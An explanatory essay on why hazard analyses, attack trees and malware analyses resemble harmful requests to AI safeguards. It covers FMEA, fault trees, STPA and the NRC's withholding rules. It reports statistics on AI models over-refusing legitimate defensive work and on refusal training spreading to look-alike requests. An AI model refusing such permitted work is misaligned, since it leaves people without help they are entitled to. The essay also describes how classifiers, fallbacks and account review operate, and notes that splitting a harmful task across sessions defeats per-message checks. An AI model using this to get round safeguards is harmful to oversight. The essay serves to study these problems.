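# Why safety engineering language resembles harmful intent to AI safeguards

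## What safety engineers write and what AI safeguards check

Safety engineering is the work of finding out how a system could harm people before it does so. Safety engineers describe explosions, break-ins and malfunctions in detail because they can't design against an accident they haven't thought through. More and more of them use AI models for part of this writing. The companies that run these models equip them with safeguards, which are mechanisms inside or around a model that stop or limit its help with harmful tasks. A safeguard can block a description of harm as if it were an attempt to cause harm.

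Two people might ask an AI model, "How does this piece of malware stay on a computer after a restart?" One works in a hospital's IT department and has found the program on a server. The other wants to build something like it. Security specialists call this persistence. MITRE, a US non-profit that publishes a catalogue of attack techniques, uses the word for whatever lets an intruder keep access to a system through restarts, password changes and similar interruptions. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) uses a question of this kind to show that a defender and an attacker can use identical words with different intentions, so a safeguard would need something besides the wording to tell them apart.

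Campbell and colleagues also measured how often models refused legitimate requests, using 2,390 prompts that student teams had typed while defending live systems at a US collegiate competition. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them, counting vague and deflecting answers as refusals. For malware analysis, the hospital employee's task, the figure was 34.3%. Those models and percentages are long out of date, but the problem remains. In October 2026, the help page for Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* still carried a warning that safety classifiers may interrupt malware analysis by ordinary users of the company's Claude models.

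### The documents

The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson writes in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) that most of the standard methods are 50 to 70 years old. They differ mainly in where the analyst starts.

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an engineer makes a table of each component, the ways it can fail and what each failure would do to the rest of the system, then rates how bad that would be. The US military issued a procedure for FMEA in 1949. Teams use the table to decide which parts need a spare, an alarm or a redesign. The ratings depend heavily on the setting. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, describes a humanoid robot whose arm moves unexpectedly. The danger is low in a supervised factory cell, high in a rehabilitation clinic, and critical in the home of someone with dementia who may not react to a warning.

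A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) starts from how a plant is supposed to run. The team goes through the pipes and vessels with guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse", and asks what would happen if flow, temperature or pressure deviated from the design in that way. Imperial Chemical Industries developed the method in the 1960s. The study produces a list of actions for the designers, which is often long. Leveson reports that a HAZOP of one carbon dioxide removal system at a fertiliser plant generated 436 actions.

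In fault tree analysis, the analyst writes one bad outcome at the top of a diagram and traces it back, through "and" and "or" branches, to the combinations of smaller failures that would cause it. Bell Laboratories devised the method in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile. Its main use is to find where only a few failures would be enough to cause the outcome.

Probabilistic risk assessment estimates how often each failure happens, how often dangerous combinations of failures occur, and how much damage they do. Its first full-scale use was the 1975 Reactor Safety Study of American nuclear plants. Operators and regulators use the results to compare a plant's risk with a limit and to choose between fixes. The simplest version multiplies the probabilities of separate failures, which is valid only if the failures are independent. For example, the result is wrong if poor maintenance makes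 both a pump and its backup more likely to fail.

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is much newer. Leveson set out the theory behind it in a 2012 book and published a handbook with John Thomas in 2018. STPA treats accidents as failures of control, whether or not a part breaks. One of Leveson's examples is the 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk plant in the Netherlands. An automatic system shut the gas outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, as designed. With the gas trapped and the reaction still running, the pressure rose until the reactor exploded.

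An STPA team names the losses it wants to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. It then draws the control structure, which shows who or what commands each part and on what feedback. Next it looks for "unsafe control actions", commands that would be dangerous in some circumstances, and works out scenarios in which a person or a computer would give them. Each one yields a constraint that the design has to enforce. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes this chain. The method covers sabotage as well as accidents. Leveson states explicitly that STPA does not distinguish intentional causes from unintentional ones; the analyst looks for every scenario that ends in the loss so that designers can remove it.

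Red-teaming is authorised testing in which people or programs act as the adversary to find weaknesses. The name comes from Cold War exercises in which American planners assigned the Soviet side to a "red" team. Testers report which attacks worked so that the system's owner can fix the weaknesses. AI companies also red-team their own systems extensively. One part of the automated red-teaming for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released that September, used an estimated 200,000 hours of AI-chip time.

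Here is how one line from each document might look for an imaginary chemical reactor with a cooling pump, a relief valve and an automatic controller.

| Method | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| FMEA | Cooling pump seizes; no coolant reaches the reactor; severity high; fit a standby pump. |
| HAZOP | Cooling line, "no flow": valve left shut after maintenance; reactor overheats; add a low-flow alarm. |
| Fault tree analysis | Vessel bursts if the reaction runs away AND the relief valve sticks. |
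| Probabilistic risk assessment | Runaway reaction once in 100 years; relief valve sticks 1 time in 100; burst vessel once in 10,000 years. |
| STPA | Controller keeps heating while pressure rises; it must cut the heat above a set pressure. |
| Red-teaming | Testers reached the controller from an office laptop; separate the two networks. |

Language models can draft nearly all of this. Siddique lists studies since 2024 in which they produced fault trees, FMEA tables and HAZOP reports. In a study of STPA, experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT wrote. Tetteh and colleagues ran their own STPA tool on models from five vendors and got between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. An engineer using such a tool repeatedly asks an AI model for ways a machine could hurt somebody.

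### One request on its way through an AI service

Suppose the hospital employee pastes part of the malware into a chat window and asks her question. Several safeguards could block the answer. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), each safeguard is imperfect alone, but together they make a model very difficult to misuse. They also use different information, which matters more for her than how many there are.

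The model itself may decline the engineer's request. Refusal training teaches it to turn down requests that its developer judges harmful, and it can base its decision only on the conversation, which includes her question, the earlier messages and the code she pasted. She can add that she works for a hospital, but an attacker could make the same claim, and the model cannot check who is typing.

Safety classifiers are smaller AI systems, separate from the main model, that label requests or answers as allowed or blocked. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that these checks run on every request to its Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 models and cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory. Text that the user never typed can therefore trigger a classifier. In the hospital employee's case, the classifiers check the malware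 sample as well as her question.

OpenAI runs its classifiers in two stages. A fast classifier checks only whether a conversation touches biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model, the "safety reasoner", identifies which category in a list of threats the answer falls under, if any, and blocks high-risk answers. For some higher-risk uses, another classifier monitors the answering model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while writing, and pauses the answer for a second check when they resemble the start of something harmful. Her question and the attacker's would both reach the safety reasoner, since both are plainly about cybersecurity.

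An engineer whose request is blocked may still get an answer. When a cyber classifier flags a request to Opus 5.5, Anthropic may fall back to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and label the reply with that model's name. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards, which may block the request too. Fallback doesn't reveal anything new about the engineer, but it reduces the harm of a wrong guess, because a defender gets a weaker answer instead of none and an attacker gets only what the weaker model would have given him anyway. Software developers who send requests by program get a terser result when a request to Claude Fable 5 is refused, with Anthropic returning a category such as "cyber".

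Other checks come after the conversation and draw on the account's history. OpenAI sends accounts that exceed risk thresholds to deeper automated review and, in certain cases, to a human reviewer, who may act on signs of malice or a pattern of escalation. OpenAI reasons that a user can split a harmful project into steps that are each permissible and spread them over many sessions. No check on a single message would catch that. This review can favour the hospital employee, whose other questions are presumably about patching servers, but it comes too late to get her an answer this morning.

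Anthropic's verification scheme ties identity to the account. Her hospital would apply once, giving details of the organisation and the applicant and describing its security work and its own security controls. An administrator would then assign her a seat. The scheme has three tiers and reduces blocks on members' security work. In return, it normally requires data retention and human review of automated flags. Anthropic aims to respond within seven business days, which is too slow for a security team that discovers the scheme during an attack.

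Account checks can also tighten the rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a stricter refusal boundary for accounts that the company assesses as higher risk. Loosening the rules has a large effect. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on writing proof-of-concept exploits, small programs that demonstrate that a flaw is real. The same model completed 2.4% of the tasks with ordinary account permissions and 92% with those granted by Daybreak Blue, the company's access programme for defenders.

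### Two kinds of mistake

A safeguard that must either block or allow a request can err by blocking a legitimate one (a false positive) or allowing a harmful one (a false negative). A request that falls back to a weaker model counts as blocked, even though the user still gets some answer.

OpenAI reports that SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested GPT-6 Astra, with its safeguards on, using a set of biology requests. SecureBio had sorted the requests beforehand into those a model should refuse and those it should answer.

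| | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| **Should be refused** | Correct block: 82.9% | False negative: 17.1% |
| **Should be answered** | False positive: 4.7% | Correct pass: 95.3% |

Each row adds up to 100%, so the table does not show what share of all blocked requests were legitimate. That share depends on how common harmful requests are among real users. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused only 66.2% of the harmful requests in the top row but answered 99% of the legitimate ones in the bottom row. OpenAI therefore roughly halved the false negatives, while false positives rose from about 1% to nearly 5%.

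Both error rates depend on someone's judgement of what a model should refuse. The false negative rate also doesn't measure damage, since SecureBio had observed that the answers that got through from the earlier model varied considerably in risk.

### Topic, help and purpose

People who argue about whether a request is "dangerous" often mean different things by the word. They may mean the request's topic, what an answer would help the reader do that he couldn't do before, or the person's purpose in asking. The hospital employee and the attacker ask about the same topic. If they get the same answer, they also get the same help, and only their purposes differ.

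Topic is the easiest of these to detect and the least informative. Anthropic has set out which cybersecurity uses the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 should block. It lists malware reverse engineering, or taking a malicious program apart to see how it works, as benign. It lists persistence as "high-risk dual use", meaning that it has a high potential for harm but is also part of a security professional's ordinary work. A question about how a particular piece of malware survives a restart arguably falls into both categories. A news report about the same malware would be on the same topic but would hardly help an attacker.

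Help is harder to judge because it depends on what people can already get elsewhere. Anthropic, for example, wants Fable 5 to find software flaws that other widely available models can find, but wants the classifiers to block searches for flaws those models would miss. Both kinds of request concern the same topic and may come from the same user. What the rule allows also changes over time, since many models may be able to find a flaw next year that only one can find now.

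A text may give no sign of its purpose. MITRE writes its catalogue from the attacker's point of view, with entries that start from what the adversary is trying to achieve. Attackers can read these entries, but MITRE's *APT29 Techniques Mapped to Mitigations and Data Sources* (2020) also directs defenders to them to learn how a given group operates and how to detect and stop it.

Anthropic says that context separates legitimate from harmful cases of the high-risk activities, specifically "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". The wording of a request can't establish either. A classifier that looks at one exchange can judge the topic fairly well and the help involved less reliably. Evidence about purpose has to come mostly from account history and identity checks, and even these are indirect. OpenAI plans for the possibility that a verified employee goes beyond the work her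 employer approved, or that a thief takes over her account.

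## Why a hazard analysis can read like a plan to cause harm

A safety engineer and a saboteur both want to know what would be enough to make a system fail. The engineer wants to change the system before it fails, but much of what she writes would look the same if she wanted to cause the failure, and even a very small fault tree shows why.

### Two pumps and a power supply

An imaginary plant needs cooling water. Either pump A or pump B can supply enough alone, but both run on the same power supply, so the plant loses its cooling if both pumps fail or if the power fails. The analyst writes "cooling lost" at the top of a fault tree. An "or" branch below it leads to "power fails" and "both pumps fail", and an "and" branch divides "both pumps fail" into "pump A fails" and "pump B fails".

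She works out the minimal cut sets from the tree. A minimal cut set is a smallest combination of component failures that is enough to cause the system failure. This tree has two, {A, B} and {power}. The failure of pump A alone isn't one, because pump B keeps the water flowing. {A, power} isn't one either, because a power failure would be enough without A.

Suppose each pump fails 1 time in 100 when the plant needs it, the power fails 1 time in 1,000, and the failures are independent. She multiplies the probabilities within each cut set and adds up the results:

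P(cooling lost) ≈ (0.01 × 0.01) + 0.001 = 0.0011

The sum double-counts the rare case in which both pumps and the power fail, but here that changes the answer by only about one part in 11,000. Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002), in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, NASA's guide to the method, accept this shortcut when the probabilities are below about 0.1.

Power accounts for about 91% of the total (0.001 of 0.0011), so adding a third pump would lower the total by only 9%. A backup power supply that fails 1 time in 100 would reduce power's contribution to 0.00001 and the total to 0.00011, a tenfold cut. The pumps would then make up 91% of the remaining risk and be the next thing to work on.

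All this assumes that the pumps fail independently, but identical parts may not. Stamatelatos and colleagues mention check valves that workers installed backwards, a mistake nobody noticed because nobody tested the valves afterwards. If pump B failed in one of every ten cases where pump A did, the pair would contribute 0.001, as much as the power supply.

Real fault trees can have more than a million minimal cut sets, and ranking makes them manageable. Stamatelatos and colleagues report that in many past analyses, fewer than 20% of the basic events accounted for more than 90% of the probability of the accident. Some industries have used such rankings to cut spending on activities such as testing and maintenance by as much as 40% without increasing risk.

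The same ranking shows where the plant is weakest. Power makes up 91% of the risk and is a cut set by itself, so a reader can tell that this one failure would be enough to stop the cooling. Another standard measure, "risk achievement worth", is even closer to a saboteur's way of thinking. The analyst assumes that a component has definitely failed, which is what a saboteur would try to bring about, and calculates how far the probability of losing cooling rises. It rises from 0.0011 to about 0.011 if pump A has failed, and to 1 if the power has. Engineers use these figures to decide which failures they most need to prevent and plan for.

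The rules for drawing a fault tree make a hazard analysis read even more like a plan to cause harm. Stamatelatos and colleagues tell analysts to word every entry as a fault, to state precisely what goes wrong and under what conditions, and to leave out successes. Under their "No Miracles Rule", an analyst can't assume that a lucky failure elsewhere will stop the accident. If a working component would stop it, the tree has to include the faults that would disable that component. The finished diagram can look like a list of a plant's defences and how each one fails.

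An analyst can also draw the reverse, a success tree, which shows what has to work for the accident not to happen. In the example, cooling is safe as long as the power and at least one pump are working. Stamatelatos and colleagues point out that the two trees are logically equivalent, so an engineer can derive either from the other. The information that would interest a saboteur comes from the logic of the plant, so a success tree would contain it too.

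Engineers have good reasons to keep writing about failure. Leveson cites the inquiry into the 2006 crash of a British Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan, which found that the safety work had concentrated on showing that the aircraft was safe when it should have looked for unsafe features. Early in the Apollo programme, a calculation gave an unacceptably low probability of getting astronauts to the Moon and back. Stamatelatos and colleagues write that the result discouraged NASA from doing quantitative risk analysis until after the *Challenger* accident in 1986.

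### The same logic with an attacker

A fault tree treats failures as chance events. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999), an article for programmers, replaces them with the actions of an adversary. The attacker's goal is at the top of the tree, and the ways of reaching it are underneath. In the first example, the goal is to open a safe. A thief could pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or arrange for someone to install it badly. Some methods have more than one requirement. To overhear the combination, for example, the thief has to be listening and get the owner to say it aloud.

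| | Fault tree | Attack tree |
|---|---|---|
| Top of the tree | An accident | An attacker's goal |
| Typical number on each entry | Probability | Cost |
| "And" branch | Multiply the probabilities | Add the costs |
| "Or" branch | Add the probabilities | Take the cheapest |

Schneier uses the tree to test defences. In his example, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the combination, which costs $20,000. If the owner paid that person enough to raise the price of a bribe to $80,000, the cheapest attack would be to threaten them instead, which costs $60,000. Her security would improve, but by less than the increase in the bribe.

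Applying the "or" rule to the cooling plant gives a different ranking from the engineer's. Suppose an intruder would have to spend $10,000 to disable each pump and $50,000 to disable the power supply, which is behind a locked door. Disabling both pumps would cost him $20,000, so they are the better target, even though they contribute only 9% of the accident risk. The backup power supply cut that risk tenfold, but it doesn't raise the cost of the cheapest attack. The list of combinations is as useful to the intruder as to the engineer, but the engineer's ranking would have led him to the power supply, the more expensive target.

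Attack trees are a tool for defenders, but the instructions for making one can sound like instructions for planning an attack. Schneier advises analysts to think of every attack they can against each goal, then to give the tree to someone else who can add more, and to repeat this for months if necessary. He also tells them to consider who the attacker is, since a gang may be willing to go to prison and bored graduate students probably won't resort to blackmail. The exercise often shows that people have been worrying about the wrong thing. Users of the email encryption program PGP, for example, used to argue about how long their keys should be, when it was far easier to get at a message on the owner's computer than to break the encryption.

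### Using words and mentioning them

Hazard analyses can look harmful partly because they contain alarming statements that nobody is asserting. Philosophers distinguish between using words and mentioning them. "Bananas have a peel" uses the word "bananas", while "'Bananas' has seven letters" mentions it. Someone who quotes a lie to correct it is mentioning the lie. Similarly, an engineer who writes "the relief valve sticks shut" in a fault tree isn't reporting that the valve has stuck or telling anyone to jam it.

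Social media moderation provides evidence that software can miss this difference. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) collected 1,826 texts that were hateful or contained misinformation, each with a reply opposing it. The replies often repeated words from the originals, on average about three and a half in a row. They asked language models whether each text used the harmful language or only mentioned it. GPT-4, the best of the three models, mistook mention for use in 20% of the replies to hate speech and 23% of the replies to misinformation.

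They also ran the texts through systems for detecting hate speech and misinformation. GPT-4 flagged about 9% of the replies arguing against hate speech as hateful, and 10% of the replies arguing against misinformation as misinformation. Older tools did worse. One setting of Perspective, a widely used system for scoring comments, flagged 20% of the replies to hate speech, and a fake-news detector flagged 98% of the replies to misinformation.

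A low rate of such mistakes doesn't prove that a model can tell use from mention. When GPT-3.5 Turbo sorted the misinformation texts, it wrongly labelled only 8% of the replies as use, but it also labelled half of the real misinformation as mention, because it leaned towards that label overall.

The two kinds of error tended to occur together. GPT-4 flagged 16% of the replies it had earlier mistaken for use, compared with 5% of those it had sorted correctly. Some replies may be hard to judge in any test, so this doesn't prove that one mistake causes the other. But Gligorić and colleagues found that prompts explaining the distinction reduced the errors, which suggests that the confusion caused at least some of them. These models are old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

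The distinction between using and mentioning words applies only partly to safety engineering. An insult loses most of its force when someone quotes it to object to it, but working instructions are just as useful when quoted. The distinction can therefore show that a document is harmless if only its language is alarming. If the document contains information an attacker could use, its author's disapproval makes no difference. For most hazard analyses, then, it matters how much of this information they contain.

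### What an attacker would still need

A fault tree usually contains very little of the detail someone would need to cause the failures it lists. Stamatelatos and colleagues advise analysts to stop at major components, such as valves and pumps, or at events such as a fire or an identifiable human error. "Valve failed closed" is a complete entry. The tree doesn't explain how anyone could cause that failure or where in the plant the valve is.

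Engineers stop a fault tree before it reaches individual parts for practical reasons, not for secrecy. A valve can have more than a hundred parts, and engineers have little or no data on how often most of them fail. Extending the tree to that level wastes effort and makes the results harder to understand. Stamatelatos and colleagues have seen more trees that go too deep than trees that stop too early.

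Hazard analyses also end in recommended fixes. A hostile reader could skip these, and they protect the plant only once its operators carry them out. Once the cooling plant has its backup power supply, a power failure alone can't stop the cooling, and the weakness described in the old fault tree is gone. Until then the weakness is real, so a list of problems is more sensitive before they are fixed than after.

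Other kinds of safety writing give an attacker more. The table puts them in rough order, from least usable detail to most.

| Document | Most specific thing it usually contains | What an attacker would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of a probabilistic risk assessment | How likely an accident is and which systems matter most | Nearly everything |
| FMEA, HAZOP or fault tree | Which components fail, in what state and in what combination | Their location, access to them and a way to make them fail |
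| STPA | Which commands are dangerous, and when | Access to the controls and a way to give the command |
| Attack tree | Possible methods and their relative cost | The skill and the exact steps |
| Malware analysis | How a working malicious program does its job | Sometimes only a target and some adaptation |
| Red-team report | Steps that worked against a particular system | Often only access, if nobody has fixed the flaw |

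The documents up to the attack tree describe what could go wrong, but from the malware analysis onward they describe something that already works. A malware analyst has to explain the program accurately enough for others to detect and remove it, and parts of that explanation could also help someone build a similar program. A red team often has to break in to convince the owner that a flaw is real. This demonstration is itself an attack. It is legitimate because the owner permitted it, but it would look much the same if a criminal had carried it out.

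This order is only approximate, because detail can vary a lot within each kind of document. A full risk assessment of a named power station, with its fault trees, may deserve more caution than a textbook chapter on malware. Authors can also leave details out. Schneier notes that someone who includes a safe in a larger attack tree needs to know only how hard the safe is to open, not how to open it. He thought this would appeal to a national security agency that wanted to keep its expertise on attacks in separate compartments. A red team can similarly tell managers how serious a flaw is and give the steps for exploiting it only to the people who will fix it.

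### When governments restricted safety analyses

Some governments have decided that certain safety analyses are dangerous to publish. In the United States, operators of industrial sites that handle certain hazardous chemicals must file risk management plans with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). One part of the plan, the offsite consequence analysis, estimates how far beyond the site an accidental release could seriously harm people, in a worst case and in some alternative scenarios. Local residents and emergency services have an interest in these estimates.

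The U.S. Congress restricted access to these analyses in the *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (1999) because it feared that terrorists or other criminals could use them if they appeared on the internet. But Congress recognised that publicity also gives companies a reason to prevent accidents, and it ordered the President to have both effects assessed within a year. The Justice Department and the EPA issued the resulting rules, which had to limit the risk of both accidental releases and crime, as *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (August 2000).

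The restrictions mainly limit bulk access. Members of the public can still read paper copies for a limited number of sites, and the Code of Federal Regulations requires at least 50 reading rooms. According to EPA's *Federal Reading Rooms for Risk Management Plans (RMP)*, visitors could take notes on up to ten facilities a month but couldn't make photocopies. Qualified researchers can get the analyses with the names of the sites if they agree not to pass them on. The law also forbids officials to publish state or national rankings of named sites based on the analyses. Such a ranking would help a government decide which sites to inspect first, but attackers could also use it to choose targets.

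Congress wanted neighbours to be informed, so it gave each company, with some exceptions, 180 days to hold a public meeting about what its plan meant for the area. Small businesses could post a summary instead, and any company could publish its own analysis. The Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Facility Security* describes limiting terrorists' access to information as possibly the cheapest way to reduce the risk, but warns that such limits also leave the public less informed and make facility owners less accountable.

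Nuclear regulators faced a similar choice after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Fault tree analysis was already public, since the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had itself published the first version of the standard textbook, *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981). The agency was worried about the results for particular plants. In *Criteria to Be Used When Deciding Whether to Withhold Information*, it told staff to limit the release of plant-specific information that would clearly help someone plan an assault. One possible example was material from individual plant examinations, in which operators had studied how their own reactors could suffer a severe accident.

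*Withholding Sensitive Unclassified Information Concerning Nuclear Power Reactors from Public Disclosure* (Reyes, 2004), written by the NRC's most senior staff official, describes how NRC staff had been withholding risk studies that identified critical combinations of equipment, which is roughly what a list of minimal cut sets does. In 2003 the staff proposed releasing most of these studies again. The information was already public elsewhere, and the NRC increasingly used such studies in routine decisions, which made them awkward to withhold. The commissioners wanted a stricter test. The staff had been withholding information that would give a terrorist a clear and significant benefit, but from May 2004 they were to withhold anything that "could reasonably be expected to be useful" to a terrorist.

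Even under the stricter test, Reyes saw little reason to hide most of the risk studies. He didn't think an adversary would gain anything from numbers showing how much each system contributes to a plant's risk, such as the 91% for the power supply in the example. He saw a stronger case for withholding the combinations of systems whose loss, after a given initial fault, would damage the reactor core. But those combinations were also public, and he didn't expect to withhold them unless they were part of security work.

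His proposed guidance was stricter about details that would bring an attacker closer to acting. Staff were to withhold drawings showing exactly where equipment was inside a building. They were also to wait until the information was out of date before releasing reports of uncorrected weaknesses or news that important safety equipment was out of service. Detailed computer models of plant risk remained off limits.

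The NRC's decision to release an analysis sometimes depended on why someone had done it. The NRC would release a study of whether a structure could withstand high winds, but not one of how an explosive charge could make it fail, even if both concerned the same structure. It could publish a general description of a safety system, but not an assessment of how an attack might affect that system. NRC staff could apply this rule because they knew who had written each document and why. A safeguard reading a single request generally lacks that information.

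The commissioners approved the approach in November 2004. In their decision, recorded in *Staff Requirements* (Vietti-Cook, 2004), they also reminded staff of the "great benefit" of being as open with the public as possible. The NRC's *Withholding of Sensitive Information for Nuclear Power Reactors*, last updated in 2023, still refers to the 2004 guidance.

Lyman (2011), in *NRC Document Details the Secret History of Nuclear Industry Stonewalling After 9/11*, accepted that some information could help terrorists but argued that the NRC had withheld far too much about plant security. Lyman worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group often critical of the nuclear industry. Reyes was concerned that if the rules on design and operating information were too strict, the people running a reactor might share less of it with one another, which could make the reactor less safe.

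## How refusal training makes models react to resemblance

NRC staff could consider who had written a study and why, but an AI model usually has only the conversation to go on. Refusal training works mostly by example, so a model trained to refuse harmful requests also learns, to some degree, to refuse requests that resemble them.

### How refusal spreads to similar requests

A developer collects harmful requests, pairs each one with a refusal, and mixes these pairs with a much larger number of ordinary requests and good answers. For every pair, the training program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the desired answer slightly more likely. A small share of refusals is enough. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three small open models on 20,000 ordinary pairs and 1,000 refusals. The two larger models then responded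 safely to more than 90% of harmful test requests. But the training also raised the refusal rate for harmless requests that looked harmful to more than 20%.

This happens because no parameter belongs to a single request. An adjustment that makes the model refuse one request also changes its answers to others. If x is the harmful request in training and x′ is some other request, the effect is roughly

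change in P(refusal | x′) ∝ K(x′, x)

K measures whether the model's outputs for two requests depend on the same parameters in the same way. As an invented example, suppose a training step on "How do I kill a person?" makes the model 10 percentage points more likely to refuse that question. If K for "How do I kill a Python process?" (a running computer program) is 0.6 of its value for the original question, the model becomes about 6 points more likely to refuse it. For a question about hurricanes, with K at 0.05 of the original value, the increase is half a point. Lu and colleagues measured K on small sets of real prompts. It was high between harmful requests and their harmless look-alikes, and it hardly changed during training, so ordinary refusal training didn't reduce this overlap. In the early and middle stages of training, even a request to describe how a hurricane forms had about a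 10% chance of being refused.

Each harmful example a model is trained to refuse makes it more likely to refuse that text and, to a lesser degree, other texts it processes similarly. After a thousand examples, these effects overlap, and the model becomes more likely to refuse a broad range of text that resembles the examples. A fault tree for a chemical reactor may well fall within that range because the model processes it much like a request for help with sabotage, even if no one trained the model to refuse fault trees.

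Harmful examples also contain harmless parts. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) give the example of a request for help making a video in which actors pose as satisfied customers. The deception is the reason to refuse, but the training pair attaches the refusal to the whole text, including the polite request for help and the wish to make a video, without marking which part was the problem. Xue and colleagues call the harmless parts that become associated with refusal "refusal triggers".

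To test this, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful element from each training request. The model refused about 4% of these harmless remainders before training and 71% afterwards. They then had the remainders rewritten in three stages, each less like the original, and the refusal rate fell to 45% by the last stage. Refusal therefore declined gradually as the text grew less like the training requests, when it should have stopped as soon as the harm was removed. The experiment exaggerates the effect because it used an "uncensored" model that had to learn refusal almost from nothing, but it shows the mechanism clearly.

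The wording of the refusals matters too. A stock apology fits every harmful request, so a model can learn when to produce it from superficial cues, without learning what is wrong with each request. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, on the same 256 harmful requests with differently worded refusals. The copy trained on the usual format, an apology followed by a reason, answered only 39% of a set of harmless questions containing alarming words. A copy trained on reasons alone answered 71%, and one whose reasons also named the act in question (counterfeiting, say, instead of "this kind of behaviour") answered 80%. The copies trained without apologies answered at most 6% of the harmful requests in two tests, compared with 2% for the usual format.

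### Tests that look for over-refusal

Over-refusal is a model's refusal of legitimate requests that resemble harmful ones. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) was the first widely used test for it. It has 250 safe questions of ten types, including questions that use figures of speech or words with two meanings and questions about violent acts in video games. It also has 200 unsafe counterparts, most of them made by changing a few words, so that a model can't get a perfect score by answering everything.

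Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 22%. It did worst on questions that were safe only because of their setting, fully refusing 24 of 25, often after acknowledging that the violence was in a game. GPT-4 fully refused 6% of all the safe questions. An early Mistral model refused almost none, but it also complied with even the most unsafe requests. Röttger and colleagues attributed over-refusal to "lexical overfitting", excessive sensitivity to particular words and phrases.

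A test with 250 handwritten questions soon became too easy. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to generate harmful requests and rewrite each one into harmless variants. Three other models voted on whether the variants were harmless. This produced 80,000 prompts, about 1,000 of which went into a hard subset because several leading models refused them. Cui and colleagues also wrote a set of toxic prompts and tested 32 models on both. Models that refused more toxic prompts also tended to refuse more of the hard harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 (1 would mean the models ranked in the same order on both). Most of the safer models had apparently become safer partly by refusing more borderline requests, including harmless ones.

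Current models do far better on the old tests. In August 2026, Jordan's *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* reported how six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google responded to harmless prompts from several public collections. Nearly every model gets nearly full marks on the older collections, which include XSTest, OR-Bench, OKTest and CoCoNot, so their scores no longer distinguish the models. The paper also includes results for a harder collection, FalseReject.

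| Collection | Harmless prompts used | Lowest and highest refusal rate among the six models |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 0.4% to 2.8% |
| OKTest | 300 | 0.3% to 1.7% |
| CoCoNot | 149 | 0% to 1.3% |
| OR-Bench, hard subset | 1,319 | 6.2% to 32.8% |
| FalseReject | 1,187 | 15.2% to 45.2% |

These figures cover only refusals that the model wrote. On the hard subset of OR-Bench, Claude Opus 5 had the lowest rate, 6.2%, but Anthropic's separate classifiers stopped another 17.4% of the prompts. That brings the total to 23.6%, and the classifiers account for nearly three quarters of it.

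It's unclear how much of the improvement on XSTest extends to other prompts, because the questions have been public since 2023 and researchers train models on them. Lu and colleagues, for instance, used all 250 safe questions in their remedy for over-refusal. A model can learn that killing a Python process is harmless without getting better at reading a hazard analysis.

A different weakness of the harder collections is that some of their "harmless" prompts may be harmful. Cui and colleagues checked their three-model vote against expert labels and found that it passed 16% of toxic prompts as safe. They estimated that toxic prompts would therefore make up only about 1.8% of the full collection. The share is probably larger in the hard subset, which consists of prompts that several models refused, because models refuse toxic prompts more often. Some of the refusals in the table may therefore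 be correct.

### Training on look-alike pairs

If training on harmful examples alone teaches a model to refuse everything that resembles them, the obvious remedy is to add similar but harmless examples. Several experiments from 2026 show how much this helps and what drawbacks it has.

In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) wanted a model that would refuse to write political manipulation but still answer factual questions about politics. They first trained Qwen3-8B, a small Chinese open model, on refusals only. Its refusals of manipulative requests rose from 9% to 85%, and unsafe answers on three broader safety tests fell from 26% to almost zero. But the model also refused 74% of XSTest's safe questions, up from 2%, even though all the training was about politics.

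They then made pairs of requests on the same subject, one harmful and one benign, and taught the model to refuse the first and answer the second. On new pairs, refusals of benign requests fell from 32.9% to 4.2%, while refusals of harmful ones fell from 91.9% to 87.7%. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the base rate, the share of all requests that are harmful. If it were 1%, then out of 10,000 such requests the model would answer about 2,850 more legitimate ones and 4 more harmful ones. A developer who thinks a single harmful answer could lead to catastrophe might still reject the trade-off.

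Training on harmless look-alikes doesn't always fully stop a model from over-refusing. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) trained two small Llama models on harmful requests written to get around refusals. Before training, the models refused 14% to 22% of harmless requests in the same style. Afterward, they refused 74% to 94%. Training on ordinary requests had a much smaller effect, so the harmful examples caused most of the rise. When the researchers alternated the harmful examples with harmless ones in the same style, the models still refused 30% to 72% of the harmless look-alikes, well above the original rates.

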